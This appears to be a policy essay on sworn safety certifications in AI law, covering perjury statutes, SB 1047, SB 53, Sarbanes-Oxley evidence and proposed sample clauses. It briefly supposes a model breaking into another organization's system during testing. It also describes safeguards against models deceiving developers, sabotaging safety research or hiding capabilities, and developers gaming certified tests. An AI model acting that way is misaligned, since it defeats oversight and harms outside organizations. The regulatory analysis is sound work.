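The three-year figure comes from Shouse Law, a criminal defense firm. Each false document is a separate offense, so two false filings could bring two sentences. The one-year offense is in California Penal Code section 131, which also allows a fine of up to $25,000 for each violation. It would apply if the state attorney general opened an investigation and the company lied in its answers.

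The words "under penalty of perjury" raise the maximum sentence by a year in California but not in federal law. In California, they also remove most of the argument over whether a document is an "instrument."

Legislators can also create a crime for one kind of document. An extract in CDTFA's *Laws, Regulations, and Annotations* sets a penalty of up to three years in prison for false certifications in support of claims under a state environmental program. By contrast, California's *Revenue and Taxation Code section 461* allows at most six months for an unsworn lie about a tax assessment.

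Creating a specific crime with a lighter penalty can unintentionally shield liars from a felony charge. In *People v. Murphy*, a woman was convicted of the section 115 felony for filing a false report that her car had been stolen. The California Supreme Court decided that the legislature had meant people who file such reports to face only a misdemeanor under the Vehicle Code. The fishing boat owner made the same argument and lost, because the specific rule in his case also covered people who made honest mistakes or filed nothing. A drafter who adds a mild penalty for lying in a safety filing should state that the felony remains available.

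### The 2024 argument about jail

By April 2024, SB 1047 already required the yearly sworn certification, according to the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024). That version exempted some models from the main duties. From the New World's *Block SB 1047* complained that a developer had to either risk a felony by claiming the exemption or go through a long compliance process. The complaint had some merit, because the exemption depended on a judgment about what a model could do, but the July text no longer contained the exemption.

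The same essay quoted a Senate committee's estimate that more perjury convictions could add hundreds of thousands of dollars to counties' jail costs. If a year in jail costs $100,000, the estimate implies several years in jail for officers of a handful of companies. That seems far too high for a crime that prosecutors rarely charge.

The startup investor Y Combinator and about 140 AI startups signed a letter arguing that, under a perjury penalty, developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software," according to Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California's AI safety bill*. *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, by the industry group Chamber of Progress, gives the hypothetical example of a criminal who writes his own malicious code and gets a model to write the email that delivers it. The model's developer might then face a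 perjury investigation, which the group compared to prosecuting Ford because a bank robber drove a Mustang.

Both claims were wrong. Perjury requires a false statement, and a developer doesn't make one when a stranger misuses its model. Even an officer who had sworn that such misuse was unlikely would have a complete defense if he believed it.

Wiener called the jail claim "categorically false" in his July 1 letter. He wrote that perjury required an intentional lie, and that good-faith mistakes and incorrect predictions about a model's performance would not qualify. He was right in substance, but "an intentional lie" was slightly too narrow, because under section 125 an officer who signs an unqualified statement without caring whether it is true might also be guilty.

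He compared the certification with a driver's license application and a tax return, but didn't mention that an American taxpayer declares the return true "to the best of my knowledge and belief," which leaves room for honest ignorance. The July text of SB 1047 called for a certification of compliance without those words, although the division could have added them when it designed the form.

Andreessen Horowitz made a narrower argument in its August reply. The certification had to describe the "nature and magnitude" of the critical harms that a model might reasonably cause, and assess the risk that following the safety framework wouldn't prevent them, so officers would be swearing to estimates. The firm expected officers to fear prosecution for leaving out "some dire consequence, regardless of likelihood," and expected their lawyers to advise listing every imaginable risk, so that the state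 would learn very little from the list.

The firm got some of the law wrong. Citing California's general jury instructions, it argued that perjury required only willfulness, which it defined as a willingness to do the act and knowledge of the facts. But the instruction for perjury also requires an intent to state something false. An officer who left out a remote danger would not have met that requirement, and the bill covered only harms that a model might "reasonably" cause. The firm also complained that no software developer had ever been required to swear to a product's risks before selling it, but under the July text, as LegiScan reproduces it, the first certification was due within 30 days after release.

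The threat of a perjury charge can lead officers to make vague statements. Suppose an officer thinks there is a 2 percent chance that the safeguards will fail, and a colleague has put it at 10 percent in an email. If she swears to 2 percent and a disaster follows, a conviction is very unlikely, because prosecutors would have to prove that she didn't believe her own figure. But she could still spend a year and a great deal of money defending herself. Her lawyer will tell her to write that the risk is "uncertain and potentially significant." Since that is true of every frontier model, the state would learn nothing useful from it.

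Andreessen Horowitz cited research on financial reporting, which found that analysts made worse decisions once disclosures passed a certain volume. That research did not examine criminal penalties. Lawyers also write defensive lists when the only danger is a civil suit, so removing the perjury clause would not have removed the incentive to write them.

Opponents would have done better to lead with a different objection, which fits the July text better than the claim about misuse. The essay *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk* pointed to duties such as protecting a model in ways "appropriate in light of the risks," and asked how developers could declare under penalty of perjury that they had met them. Leading researchers didn't agree on what would be appropriate. An officer who sincerely thought the protections adequate could sign safely, but because of section 125,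 one who didn't know whether they were adequate couldn't safely sign an unqualified statement, and the bill offered no way to declare that uncertainty.

Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) also found the jail claim misleading and noted that perjury convictions are rare because intent is hard to prove. It reported a concern that an ambitious prosecutor might use the clause against companies. California has 58 elected district attorneys who can bring criminal cases, but only the attorney general could have sought civil penalties for breaches of the bill's safety duties. A law could require the attorney general's consent before anyone prosecutes an officer over a safety statement.

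### What remained after August 2024

The amended bill dropped the penalty of perjury but kept nearly everything else about the certification. The chief technology officer or a more senior officer still had to sign a statement of compliance every year. In the California Legislature's final text, the statement had to assess possible critical harms and the risk that the framework might not prevent them. It also had to describe how the signing officer had verified compliance, including the materials reviewed, the testing done and the outside parties consulted.

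The officer's description of his own checks was the fairest part of the statement to put under oath. A chief technology officer may not know whether a model is safe, but he does know whether he opened the test report. The July text required the same oath for this description as for a forecast of catastrophe, and the August text removed the oath from both.

The amendments did fix one fault. The July text required a senior officer to sign the annual certification, but it didn't specify a signer or any contents for the first certification after a release, which was the one most likely to affect whether a dangerous model stayed on sale. The final text required the same signed statement for both.

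The bill demanded a statement "of compliance" but provided no form for a company that had not complied. An officer who knew about a skipped bioweapon test would have had to lie, miss the deadline or add an exception that the bill didn't provide for. New York's Department of Financial Services handles this better in its cybersecurity rules, which require a company to file either a certification that it materially complied or an acknowledgment that it didn't.

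Calvin wrote that the amended bill created no new criminal liability and relied on existing law about false documents. Brookings thought the change might not matter much, and Brookings was right about officers who knowingly lied. It described the replacement as "standard civil liability", but existing law included the section 115 felony, so such an officer could probably still have gone to prison for up to three years.

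The company's position changed far more. Suppose it saves $20 million by skipping the bioweapon test after a $500 million training run. Its officer then signs two false statements, one after the release and one at the end of the year. No one is hurt, and the attorney general can't prove an imminent risk.

| | July text | Text that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum civil penalty under the bill for a first violation | $50 million | None |
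| Other likely cost to the company | The state's legal fees | The state's legal fees, and perhaps $5,000 under the unfair competition law |
| Officer's longest sentence for one false statement | 4 years | Probably 3 years |

The $5,000 figure depends on a court treating each statement as a violation of California's unfair competition law, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. That law would have applied in July too, but its penalties would have added little to the $50 million. The final bill banned false statements about a developer's safety framework, but its penalty clause set no fine for breaking that ban unless the breach caused harm, posed an imminent risk or also violated the Labor Code. A judge could still have ordered the company to correct the statement.

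The bill's supporters and opponents spent the summer arguing about the officer's prison sentence. The amendments shortened it by at most a year, but the new harm trigger removed the company's fine for the same lie. Nearly all of the remaining deterrent fell on the officer, who might not have gained from the lie.

### False statements under the newer laws

SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and large developers may not mislead anyone about whether they have followed their frameworks. It doesn't require an officer to swear to safety testing. A breach can cost a large developer up to $1 million, which is small compared with a $20 million saving but 200 times the $5,000 in the example above.

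In some ways this ban is broader than perjury, since it covers a company's blog posts as well as its filings, and misleading statements that are literally true. The legislature narrowed it before passage. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an amendment exempted statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. Because a statement must meet both conditions, a company can be fined for a sincere but careless claim. If an officer believed a careless colleague and wrongly announced that the bioweapon test had taken place, the officer wouldn't have committed perjury, but the company might be fined.

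Some false documents under SB 53 probably also fall under section 115. Developers send incident reports and summaries of internal risks to the Office of Emergency Services, which is a public office, and the *Powers* decision suggests that confidentiality is no defense. A framework that a company only posts on its website is different because it isn't filed anywhere, and the same is true of what a company tells a private auditor. A drafter who relies on audits should therefore make it an offense to lie to the auditor.

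As first passed, New York's RAISE Act banned only knowing falsehoods and misleading omissions in the documents it required. The amended act follows California's approach, and Illinois's SB 315 also forbids developers from making false statements. Neither New York nor Illinois requires a sworn safety certification. In New York, however, offering a false instrument for filing is a misdemeanor, or a felony if the filer intended to defraud the state. Knowingly lying on a form is also a misdemeanor if the form carries an authorized notice saying so, and the new office could print that notice on its forms.

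The debate over the 2026 federal bills has been about approval, emergency orders and state powers rather than officers' signatures. A perjury clause would add little to any of the bills, because section 1001 already covers knowing, material lies to the Commerce Department. It is harder to say what happens when a company lies to a private evaluator, so the bills that rely on such evaluators should treat statements to them as statements to the department. California's new proposal for auditors inside AI companies raises the same problem. Legislators there could also have the auditors sign their factual findings under penalty of perjury, since the auditors would have seen the evidence themselves.

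### Three sample clauses

California law already makes it perjury to willfully enter false information on a vehicle inspection certificate (*CA Health & Safety Code Section 44059*). A mechanic can fairly swear that a car passed its emissions test on a particular day, but it would be unreasonable to make him swear that the car will never pollute. An AI safety law can likewise require sworn statements about test results without requiring anyone to swear that a system will never cause harm.

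**Tests performed.** The first clause covers what the company did:

> To the best of my knowledge and belief, the company ran every test listed in Annex A on the released model, before release and on the dates shown. It did not run the following tests promised in its safety framework: [list them, or write "none"]. I have read the dated record of each test and asked the person who ran it whether the record is complete. I declare under penalty of perjury under the laws of the State of California that this is true.

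An officer can fairly swear to all of this. The second sentence deals with the problem in *Bronston*. A company that listed nine tests and left out the tenth would be telling the literal truth, but an officer who wrote "none" would be lying. The second sentence also gives an honest officer a place to admit that the bioweapon test is missing.

The phrase "to the best of my knowledge and belief" protects an officer whom an engineer has deceived. It could also protect an officer who deliberately avoided finding out, so it doesn't apply to the third sentence. An officer who signs that sentence without ever opening the records has lied about his own conduct. The reference to California law matters because a declaration signed outside the state generally needs it to be valid in California.

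**Results obtained.** The second clause covers what the tests found:

> To the best of my knowledge and belief, Annex B gives the score from every recorded run of each test in Annex A, on the released model and on any version tested in the 30 days before release. It includes runs that the company stopped, repeated or discarded. I have compared these scores with the original records. I declare under penalty of perjury under the laws of the State of California that this is true.

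Suppose the company measures how often its model gives real help with a pathogen, and five runs produce 7, 9, 12, 22 and 31 percent. A statement that the model "scored 7 percent in testing" would be literally true, but the sample clause requires the company to report all five results. The 30-day rule stops the company from making a trivial change to the model after the 31 percent result and calling it new. The clause covers only recorded runs of the listed tests because testing teams also run many informal checks.

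This clause is also fair if it covers the scores and not their meaning. Whether 31 percent is alarming depends on how hard the questions were and how much the model added to an ordinary internet search. The company should explain what the scores mean in an unsworn note, where its engineers can argue freely.

**A forecast of safety.** The third clause looks simple, and legislators may find it the most tempting:

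> I declare under penalty of perjury that this model does not pose an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm.

No officer can know this, so a careful one would refuse to sign or would have to rely on a prosecutor to read "I declare" as "I believe." Careless officers would sign willingly, and prosecutors could almost never prove that they didn't believe the statement. The clause would therefore mostly frighten careful officers, whose judgment the state most needs.

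Requiring a developer to state an official view on catastrophic risk might also attract a constitutional challenge. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled subjects such as hate speech. The judges thought the law probably compelled companies to express opinions on controversial questions. A developer could argue that a required view on catastrophic risk is also a compelled opinion. A requirement to list test scores would be easier to defend.

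A better version takes the forecast out of the oath and puts the evidence against it in:

> In my opinion, the safeguards in Annex C reduce the risk of catastrophic harm to an acceptable level. I do not give this opinion under penalty of perjury. After checking my messages, I have listed in Annex D every warning I recall seeing or hearing from an employee, contractor or outside evaluator who has told me that they disagree with this opinion. I declare under penalty of perjury under the laws of the State of California that this list is complete to the best of my knowledge.

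An officer can't reasonably swear that a model is safe, but she can swear that nobody has told her it is unsafe. The clause covers spoken warnings so that a company can't evade it by discouraging engineers from writing them down. Some managers might still avoid talking to pessimists, which is a good reason to let staff send warnings to the officer through a channel that keeps a record, such as the anonymous reporting process that SB 1047 would have required.

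A law with these clauses should let officers correct mistakes. In California, a jury may treat an attempted correction as a sign that the signer never meant to lie, but it does not have to. The statute could bar prosecution over an error that the officer corrects within 30 days. This protection should end once the officer learns of an investigation or an employee's complaint, since otherwise a company could file a false statement and correct it only if someone noticed.

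## Whether signed certifications change what companies do

An officer can sign a fair and precise safety statement without the company behaving any differently. A certification could change conduct because the officer fears prison or a fine. It could also lead the company to build internal checks, such as having each test team confirm its results in writing, so that the officer can sign safely. Or it might matter only later, by making it easier to prove in court that the officer knew what the company was doing. Each of these effects needs separate evidence, since a law may improve companies' records even if it frightens nobody.

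Most of the evidence comes from company accounts, which American executives have certified since 2002.

### What executives sign under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, after huge accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The chief executive and chief financial officer of every public company now sign two certifications. In one, required by section 302, they state that they have read the report, that it contains no material falsehood as far as they know, and that they have evaluated the company's internal controls, the procedures that keep errors and fraud out of its reports. According to Justia's summary of *SEC v. Jensen* (2016), a federal appeals court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can sue officers who sign false certifications, not only those who file none.

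Section 906 adds a criminal penalty. Officers certify that the report "fully complies" with the reporting rules and "fairly presents, in all material respects" the company's finances. Under *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* of the U.S. Code, an officer who certifies a report knowing that it falls short faces up to 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine, or up to 20 years and $5 million for certifying it "willfully." It isn't obvious how someone could knowingly certify a false report without doing so willfully.

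The section is headed "Failure of corporate officers to certify financial reports," but it sets no penalty for failing to certify. The Justice Department had to explain in a letter, printed in the Congressional Record (2003), that it could prosecute a willful failure under an older statute. An AI law should itself set a penalty for failing to file a required statement. Otherwise, an officer with something to hide may be better off filing nothing.

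### How investors reacted to the first sworn accounts

In June 2002, a month before the act, the SEC ordered the top two officers of 947 companies with revenue above $1.2 billion to swear that their recent accounts were accurate or explain under oath why they couldn't. Most had until August 14. If investors learned something new from the oaths, share prices should have moved.

*Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, 2007) studied the 688 companies it counted as facing the August deadline. More than 95 percent certified on time. The paper found no significant change in share prices for the companies that certified or for those that didn't, and called certification a "non-event." Nearly all the companies that failed to certify were already bankrupt or in well-publicized accounting trouble. Haslem told Yeager (2007), in *FSU researcher*,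 that "the market had already sorted out which were good or bad."

Banks reacted differently. Hirtle (2003), in *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs*, used an event study, which compares a share's return on the day of an event with the return its past behavior would predict:

abnormal return = actual return − (a + b · market return)

The study estimated a and b mainly from trading before the event. If a bank's shares normally match an index of bank shares but rise 1.4 percent on a day when the index rises 0.5 percent, the abnormal return is 0.9 percent.

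Hirtle studied 40 bank holding companies, all of which certified. Their shares gained an average of only 0.2 to 0.3 percent on the day they certified, which could have been chance. But the first two banks to certify, on July 31, gained more than 2 percent, and the shares of the banks that hadn't yet certified also rose that day. Hirtle reasoned that investors took the first two certifications as a sign that the others would follow. Adding each bank's abnormal return on July 31 to the one on its own certification day gave an average gain of 0.85 to 1 percent. The next 25 largest banks, which the order didn't cover, had no significant gain on the same days.

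That comparison makes general good news about banking an unlikely explanation. Still, a large part of the result comes from one day, which Hirtle added to the total after seeing how the returns were distributed. The gains were larger at banks whose assets were hard for outsiders to assess, which fits the idea that investors value an oath more when they can't easily check the accounts.

*CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2006) found that certifying companies generally had positive abnormal returns. The gap between the prices at which dealers would buy and sell their shares also narrowed, a sign that traders worried less about what insiders knew. The gains were larger for companies that were under investigation or had used Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor.

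These results conflict with the "non-event" finding, and the disagreement is partly about method. *Certification of Disclosure in Certain Exchange Act Reports* (Griffin 2003), a letter to the SEC enclosing a study with David Lont, criticized Bhattacharya and colleagues for including the event days in the average they used to judge whether those days were unusual, which makes an effect harder to find. Griffin and Lont found that share prices did move more than usual around the order and the certifications. But they measured only the size of the movements, which could reflect confusion as well as reassurance, and Griffin thought investors were uncertain, and possibly confused, about what certification would cost.

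I think investors learned little from the oath about most companies and perhaps slightly more about those whose accounts were hardest to check. Frontier developers are also hard to check, as opaque banks are, so outsiders might learn more from their sworn statements than the average result suggests. But share prices show only what investors believe. If fear of prison had made many executives more honest, they should have corrected a lot of old accounts before August 14, and Griffin and Lont noted that no great wave of corrections appeared. Either most of the accounts were already sound or some executives swore to false ones.

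### The trial of Richard Scrushy

Sworn certification did not stop a fraud at HealthSouth, a chain of rehabilitation hospitals. Its chief executive, Richard Scrushy, swore in August 2002 that its accounts were accurate, though the company had been inflating its profits for years. The fraud reached $2.7 billion. Weston Smith, the finance chief, at first refused to sign because he was afraid of the new Sarbanes-Oxley Act, but then he signed, and the false accounts went out. He went to the authorities the following March.

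Scrushy was the first chief executive charged under the act, according to PBS's *Ex-HealthSouth CEO Richard Scrushy Found Not Guilty on All 36 Charges*. Fifteen former executives pleaded guilty, including all five of the company's former finance chiefs, who testified against him. The Seattle Times' *Timeline of case against former HealthSouth CEO Scrushy* (2005) records that the defense rested without calling him to testify. On June 28, 2005, the jury acquitted him on every count.

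Some lawyers quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Hometown Victory for Scrushy* (2005) blamed the trial's location in Birmingham, where Scrushy was a well-known philanthropist. False certification was only one of 36 counts, and it depended on the others. Jurors who doubted that he knew about the fraud would also doubt that he had knowingly certified false accounts.

This is a serious problem for the theory that a signature makes knowledge easier to prove. A signature proves that an officer was responsible for knowing what was in a report, but not that the officer knew it was false. Prosecutors still need the emails and witnesses they would have needed without it. The signature helps much more in civil cases, where the standard of proof is lower and carelessness may be enough. In 2009, an Alabama judge hearing a shareholder suit without a jury found Scrushy responsible for the fraud and ordered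 him to pay about $2.9 billion.

### How often anyone enforces the certifications

People have gone to prison under the criminal provision, usually on other charges as well. Jeffrey Wilson ran Imperial Petroleum, whose subsidiary bought biodiesel and resold it as its own product to collect government incentives. A jury convicted him on 21 counts, including false certification, and he received 10 years in prison. An appeals court upheld the convictions (*United States v. Wilson*, 2018, Justia). He had also lied to investors, an accountant and federal investigators, so he would very likely have gone to prison without the certification charge.

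Prosecutors used the act less after the financial crisis. In CNNMoney's *Why no jail time for Wall Street* (2010), the investor Jim Chanos, who had spotted Enron's problems early, said he was "rather stunned" that nobody had brought a major case under it over the crisis. Juries and appeal judges are another obstacle. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The Limits of Individual Prosecutions in Deterring Corporate Fraud* (2024) counts one prison sentence from more than a dozen prosecutions of individuals over scandals at BP, Volkswagen, GM and Boeing. The sentencing rules allowed long terms, but prosecutors mostly failed to win convictions or to keep them on appeal.

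The SEC can sue over careless certifications as well as deliberate lies, but it rarely does. Steinberg and Steinberg (2025), in *Unflexed Muscle*, describe its enforcement against the leaders of S&P 500 companies as "nearly nonexistent." According to their summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, the SEC brought fewer than two dozen actions over certifications from 2020 to 2024, mostly against officers of small companies. By comparison, it brought 784 enforcement actions of all kinds in fiscal year 2023. It has apparently brought only one case for knowing misconduct based on a certification alone, and none for negligence.

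Suppose 4,000 listed companies each have two signers, and 1 percent of those 8,000 people sign something false in a given year. With five certification cases a year, each of the 80 false signers would have about a 6 percent chance of facing one. A maximum sentence of 20 years is much less frightening at those odds. Some of the 80 would face fraud charges anyway, but in those cases the certification adds little.

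Because there are so few AI developers, their statements would be more likely to be checked. If eight large developers each file one statement a year, an attorney general's office could check all eight against the test records. That would probably deter a dishonest signer more than adding ten years to the maximum sentence.

Sarbanes-Oxley also has a financial penalty that doesn't depend on what the officer knew. If misconduct forces a company to correct its accounts, the SEC can recover bonuses and some profits from share sales from its chief executive and finance chief. The judges in *Jensen* held that this applies even if someone else committed the misconduct. An AI law could recover the bonus an officer earned for launching on time if the safety statement used to support the launch was materially false and the officer didn't promptly correct it.

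### What changed inside companies

There is better evidence that certification made companies check more. Many finance chiefs now ask managers below them to sign "subcertifications" for their parts of the accounts, although neither the act nor the SEC's rules require it. A manager who has to sign for one division's sales figures has a reason to check them. But subcertifications can also make a case against the chief executive harder to prove, because the executive can show a jury that every manager vouched for the figures.

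Companies also began to admit weaknesses in their internal controls. Weili Ge and Sarah McVay found 261 that disclosed at least one material weakness between August 2002 and late 2004, before a separate part of the act required large companies to have those controls audited by outsiders. The section 302 certification was probably an important reason, because it required officers to evaluate the controls and tell their auditors about serious weaknesses. Peirce (2022), then an SEC commissioner, credited the act with better disclosure processes and stronger internal controls. But the outside audits had been running for years by then, so her assessment can't show how much the certification contributed.

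Some studies look for signs of manipulation in company accounts. *Do Ceo/Cfo Certifications Provide a Signal of Credible Financial Reporting?* (2014) found that companies whose officers had voluntarily certified their accounts were less likely to inflate profits. This may only mean that honest companies are more willing to certify.

India offers a better comparison. A 2013 law there made company officers certify annual profits but not quarterly ones. A company that earns 198 million rupees may be tempted to report 200 million, so manipulated profits have too many zeros and too few nines as their second digit. Indian companies' annual profits showed this pattern before the law, and it largely disappeared afterward. Quarterly profits showed no such improvement. The law changed other things too, and auditors examine annual accounts more closely than quarterly ones, so certification may not explain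 all of the improvement.

After Sarbanes-Oxley, American companies seem to have partly replaced one way of manipulating profits with another. Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys found that companies adjusted their accounting estimates less to hit profit targets but changed the business itself more, for example by cutting research spending or offering discounts to bring sales forward. An officer can safely certify the resulting accounts because they are accurate, though the company may be worse off.

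An AI developer could do something similar by training a model to do well on the tests in its safety statement. The officer could then truthfully swear to scores that are a poor guide to how the model behaves elsewhere. A law that relies on certified results should therefore let an outside evaluator add a few tests the developer hasn't seen.

### New York's cybersecurity certifications

The closest precedent for certifying technical safety work is the annual cybersecurity certification required by New York's Department of Financial Services, which also houses the state's new AI office. Since 2018, banks, insurers and other companies the department licenses have had to certify each year that they comply with its cybersecurity rules. In the original version of the certification, a senior officer or the board stated that they had reviewed the necessary documents and that, to the best of their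 knowledge, the company's program complied.

The rules require some judgments, such as whether a security program suits the company's risks. They also require specific measures, including periodic risk assessments and multi-factor authentication (logging in with something beyond a password, such as a code from a phone). The department's penalties for false or improper certifications have mostly involved specific requirements like these.

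| Company | Year | Total penalty | Some of what the department found |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Securities | 2021 | $3 million | Incomplete multi-factor authentication; two breaches not reported |
| First Unum and Paul Revere | 2021 | $1.8 million | Incomplete multi-factor authentication |
| Carnival | 2022 | $5 million | Incomplete multi-factor authentication; late reporting; poor staff training |
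| EyeMed | 2022 | $4.5 million | Nine employees sharing one email login; no adequate risk assessment |

The totals cover all the violations in each settlement, so the amount paid for the certification alone is unknown. The companies paid without the department having to prove that a particular officer had lied. The department could compare the certification with the rule and show that something was missing. These settlements are the clearest evidence that certifications can make later enforcement easier, but they involved civil penalties against companies rather than criminal trials of officers.

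The cases give less reason to think that certification prevents breaches. In all four, the department investigated after intruders had broken into the company's systems. Several of the companies had certified compliance while lacking a basic protection, so having to sign hadn't led them to install it. Other companies may have fixed such gaps before signing, but they wouldn't appear in a list of penalties. It is therefore impossible to tell from New York's record whether certification reduced the number of breaches.

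The department strengthened the rules in November 2023. The highest-ranking executive and the chief information security officer must now both sign, and the company must keep the supporting records for five years. A company that files an acknowledgment instead of a certification must identify the requirements it missed and either say when it will meet them or confirm that it already does. The department can then learn about weaknesses before anyone exploits them.

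An AI law could use nearly the same form, signed by both the chief executive and the head of testing. But the penalties would need to be higher, because every penalty in the table is well below the $20 million gain from skipping the bioweapon test.

### Whether signing first makes people more honest

For several years, psychological research seemed to show a much easier way to improve certifications. In 2012 Lisa Shu, Nina Mazar, Francesca Gino, Dan Ariely and Max Bazerman reported that people were more honest if they signed a declaration of honesty at the top of a form, before filling it in, than at the bottom. The theory was that an early signature made people think about honesty while they could still act on it.

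In one laboratory experiment, participants reported how many puzzles they had solved and received money for each. About 37 percent of those who signed at the top of the form exaggerated, compared with 79 percent of those who signed at the bottom. A field study covered more than 13,000 car insurance policies, and customers could pay less if they reported less driving. Those who signed first reported about 10 percent more miles. Some government agencies changed their forms as a result.

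In 2020 the same five researchers and two others reported that they couldn't reproduce the effect. Five experiments that varied the method, involving 4,559 people, found no benefit from signing first. A direct repeat of one of the original laboratory experiments, with 1,235 people, also found none. The team noticed that the two groups of insurance customers had started with very different mileages, which random assignment should have prevented.

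In August 2021 the blog Data Colada showed that someone had fabricated the insurance data. The mileages were spread almost evenly between zero and 50,000 and then stopped abruptly, whereas real drivers cluster around typical distances. They also lacked the round numbers that people usually give when they report their own driving. The journal retracted the 2012 paper the following month.

A drafter therefore has no good evidence that moving the signature to the top of a safety statement will make it more honest. The retraction doesn't show that signatures are useless, because the dispute was mainly about where people sign. Laboratory participants also risk only a few dollars, with no threat of prison and no lawyer. It makes sense to put the declaration after the facts it covers, so that the officer can't plausibly claim to have signed before seeing them.

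### What the signature costs

Opponents of SB 1047's perjury clause predicted that officers would flood regulators with defensive warnings. American annual reports did become much longer and more repetitive between 1996 and 2013, but Travis Dyer, Mark Lang and Lorien Stice-Lawrence traced most of the added length to new disclosure requirements. Nearly all of it concerned fair values, internal controls and risk factors. Fear of lawsuits may still explain why companies discussed the required subjects at such length. An AI law can limit the problem by asking for specific test records instead of every conceivable risk.

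There is some evidence that companies sacrifice a visible person when something goes wrong. Pozner, Mohliver and Moore compared companies just above and just below the size at which parts of Sarbanes-Oxley applied. After correcting their accounts, the larger companies were more likely than the smaller ones to replace their chief executives, but no more likely to replace their finance chiefs, who are more directly responsible for accounts. This suggests that some companies were trying to look accountable. But the study concerns the effect of the legislation as a whole, and a company may have good reasons to dismiss a chief executive whose accounts were wrong.

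Blame can also fall on subordinates instead of the person in charge. At HealthSouth, several of the executives who confessed went to prison, but the jury acquitted the man they said had directed them. If only the head of testing signs an AI safety statement, the chief executive can press for an early launch and leave the legal risk to the head of testing. Requiring both to sign, as New York does for cybersecurity, makes that harder.

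The effect on candor is the hardest drawback to measure, because nobody can count the warnings that employees decided not to write. Where the crime requires knowledge, every worrying email that reaches the signer makes a conviction easier. "I didn't know" has sometimes worked as a defense, though it failed for Bernard Ebbers, the former head of WorldCom, whom a jury convicted only months before Scrushy's acquittal. Executives can't count on ignorance to protect them, but they may still prefer not to receive such emails. A duty to keep test records, and a company penalty that doesn't depend on proving what the signer knew, would make ignorance less useful.

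### Certifying tests that nobody has standardized

Accountants have argued for decades about what "fairly presents" means, but detailed rules settle most ordinary cases. AI testing has no comparable rules yet. Two competent teams can measure how much a model helps with a pathogen and get different answers because they used different questions, gave the model different tools, or one tried harder to get around its refusals. An officer who certified that the results "fairly present" the model's dangers would have no established standard to apply.

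The internal checks are much easier to borrow. Suppose a developer promises ten tests and has each test's leader sign a short record of the model version, the date, the method and every score. An officer who has only nine records can see that one is missing before signing anything. This works even when experts disagree about what the scores mean, and the officer would also be able to catch the common mistake of testing one version and releasing another.

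It wouldn't catch a badly designed test, since everyone could sign truthfully, so the oversight office would still need its engineers.

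## Testing whole laws on three cases

A law can have a large fine or an expert office and still do nothing about a particular breach. Applying six texts to the same facts can show where that happens: SB 1047 as it stood in July 2024, SB 1047 as passed, SB 53, the amended RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 and the federal bill that Anthropic circulated in 2026.

In the first case, a developer releases a model without the bioweapon test its framework promised, and nothing happens. In the second, an officer reports that a model passed every test, knowing that it failed one. In the third, a model under internal testing breaks into another organization's system and does little damage.

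We assume that the developer is large, spent $500 million on computing to train the model and has no earlier violations. We also assume that every duty is already in force, including the audits that start in 2028. The tables leave out small penalties under general consumer law. They show no fines for Anthropic's draft because Stanciuc's account of the leaked text mentions none.

### A skipped test

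| Text | Who would learn of it, and how soon | What the state could do | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, July 2024 | Frontier Model Division, from a sworn certification due within 30 days of release; an auditor within a year | Sue for a fine, but not stop the model | $50 million |
| SB 1047 as passed | Attorney general, from an unsworn statement due within 30 days; an auditor within a year | Get an injunction | None |
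| SB 53 | Anyone who compares the framework with the release report, from launch day | Sue for a fine | $1 million |
| RAISE Act as amended | The same | Sue for a fine | $1 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | The same, and an auditor within about a year | Sue for a fine | $1 million |
| Anthropic's draft | Perhaps an outside evaluator | Nothing, unless the risk is imminent and catastrophic | None reported |

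The July text of SB 1047 let the state fine this company but not stop its model. The text that passed ruled out a fine in this case but let the state stop the model.

An injunction alone gives the company little reason to run the test on time. If the state never finds out, the company gains $20 million by skipping the test. If the state finds out, a judge orders the ten-day test, and the company loses roughly the $20 million it would have lost by testing before launch, plus legal fees and the effects of bad publicity.

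Outsiders could notice the gap sooner under the three newer state laws than officials could under SB 1047. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a large developer's release report must summarize its risk assessments and the other steps it took under its framework. Anyone can compare that report with the framework on launch day, but the comparison only works if both documents are specific, and no office has a duty to make it.

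Anthropic's draft does the least here. Stanciuc reports that it would also override some state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Depending on how Anthropic rewrites that part, the draft could remove the documents that let outsiders notice that the test is missing.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Something close to the first case came up within weeks of SB 53 taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, and a watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that the company had broken its own framework and therefore the law. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes both sides.

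OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards once a model reached a "high" level of cybersecurity risk, to stop it from deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it could do. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first OpenAI model to reach that level, and the Midas Project said the company didn't appear to have put the safeguards in place before launch.

OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, and that the safeguards were only necessary when high cybersecurity risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. The model hadn't shown that ability in OpenAI's tests, though the company admitted that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on proxies. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global rankings for completing tasks autonomously.

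OpenAI also conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model. Calvin said on X that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is."

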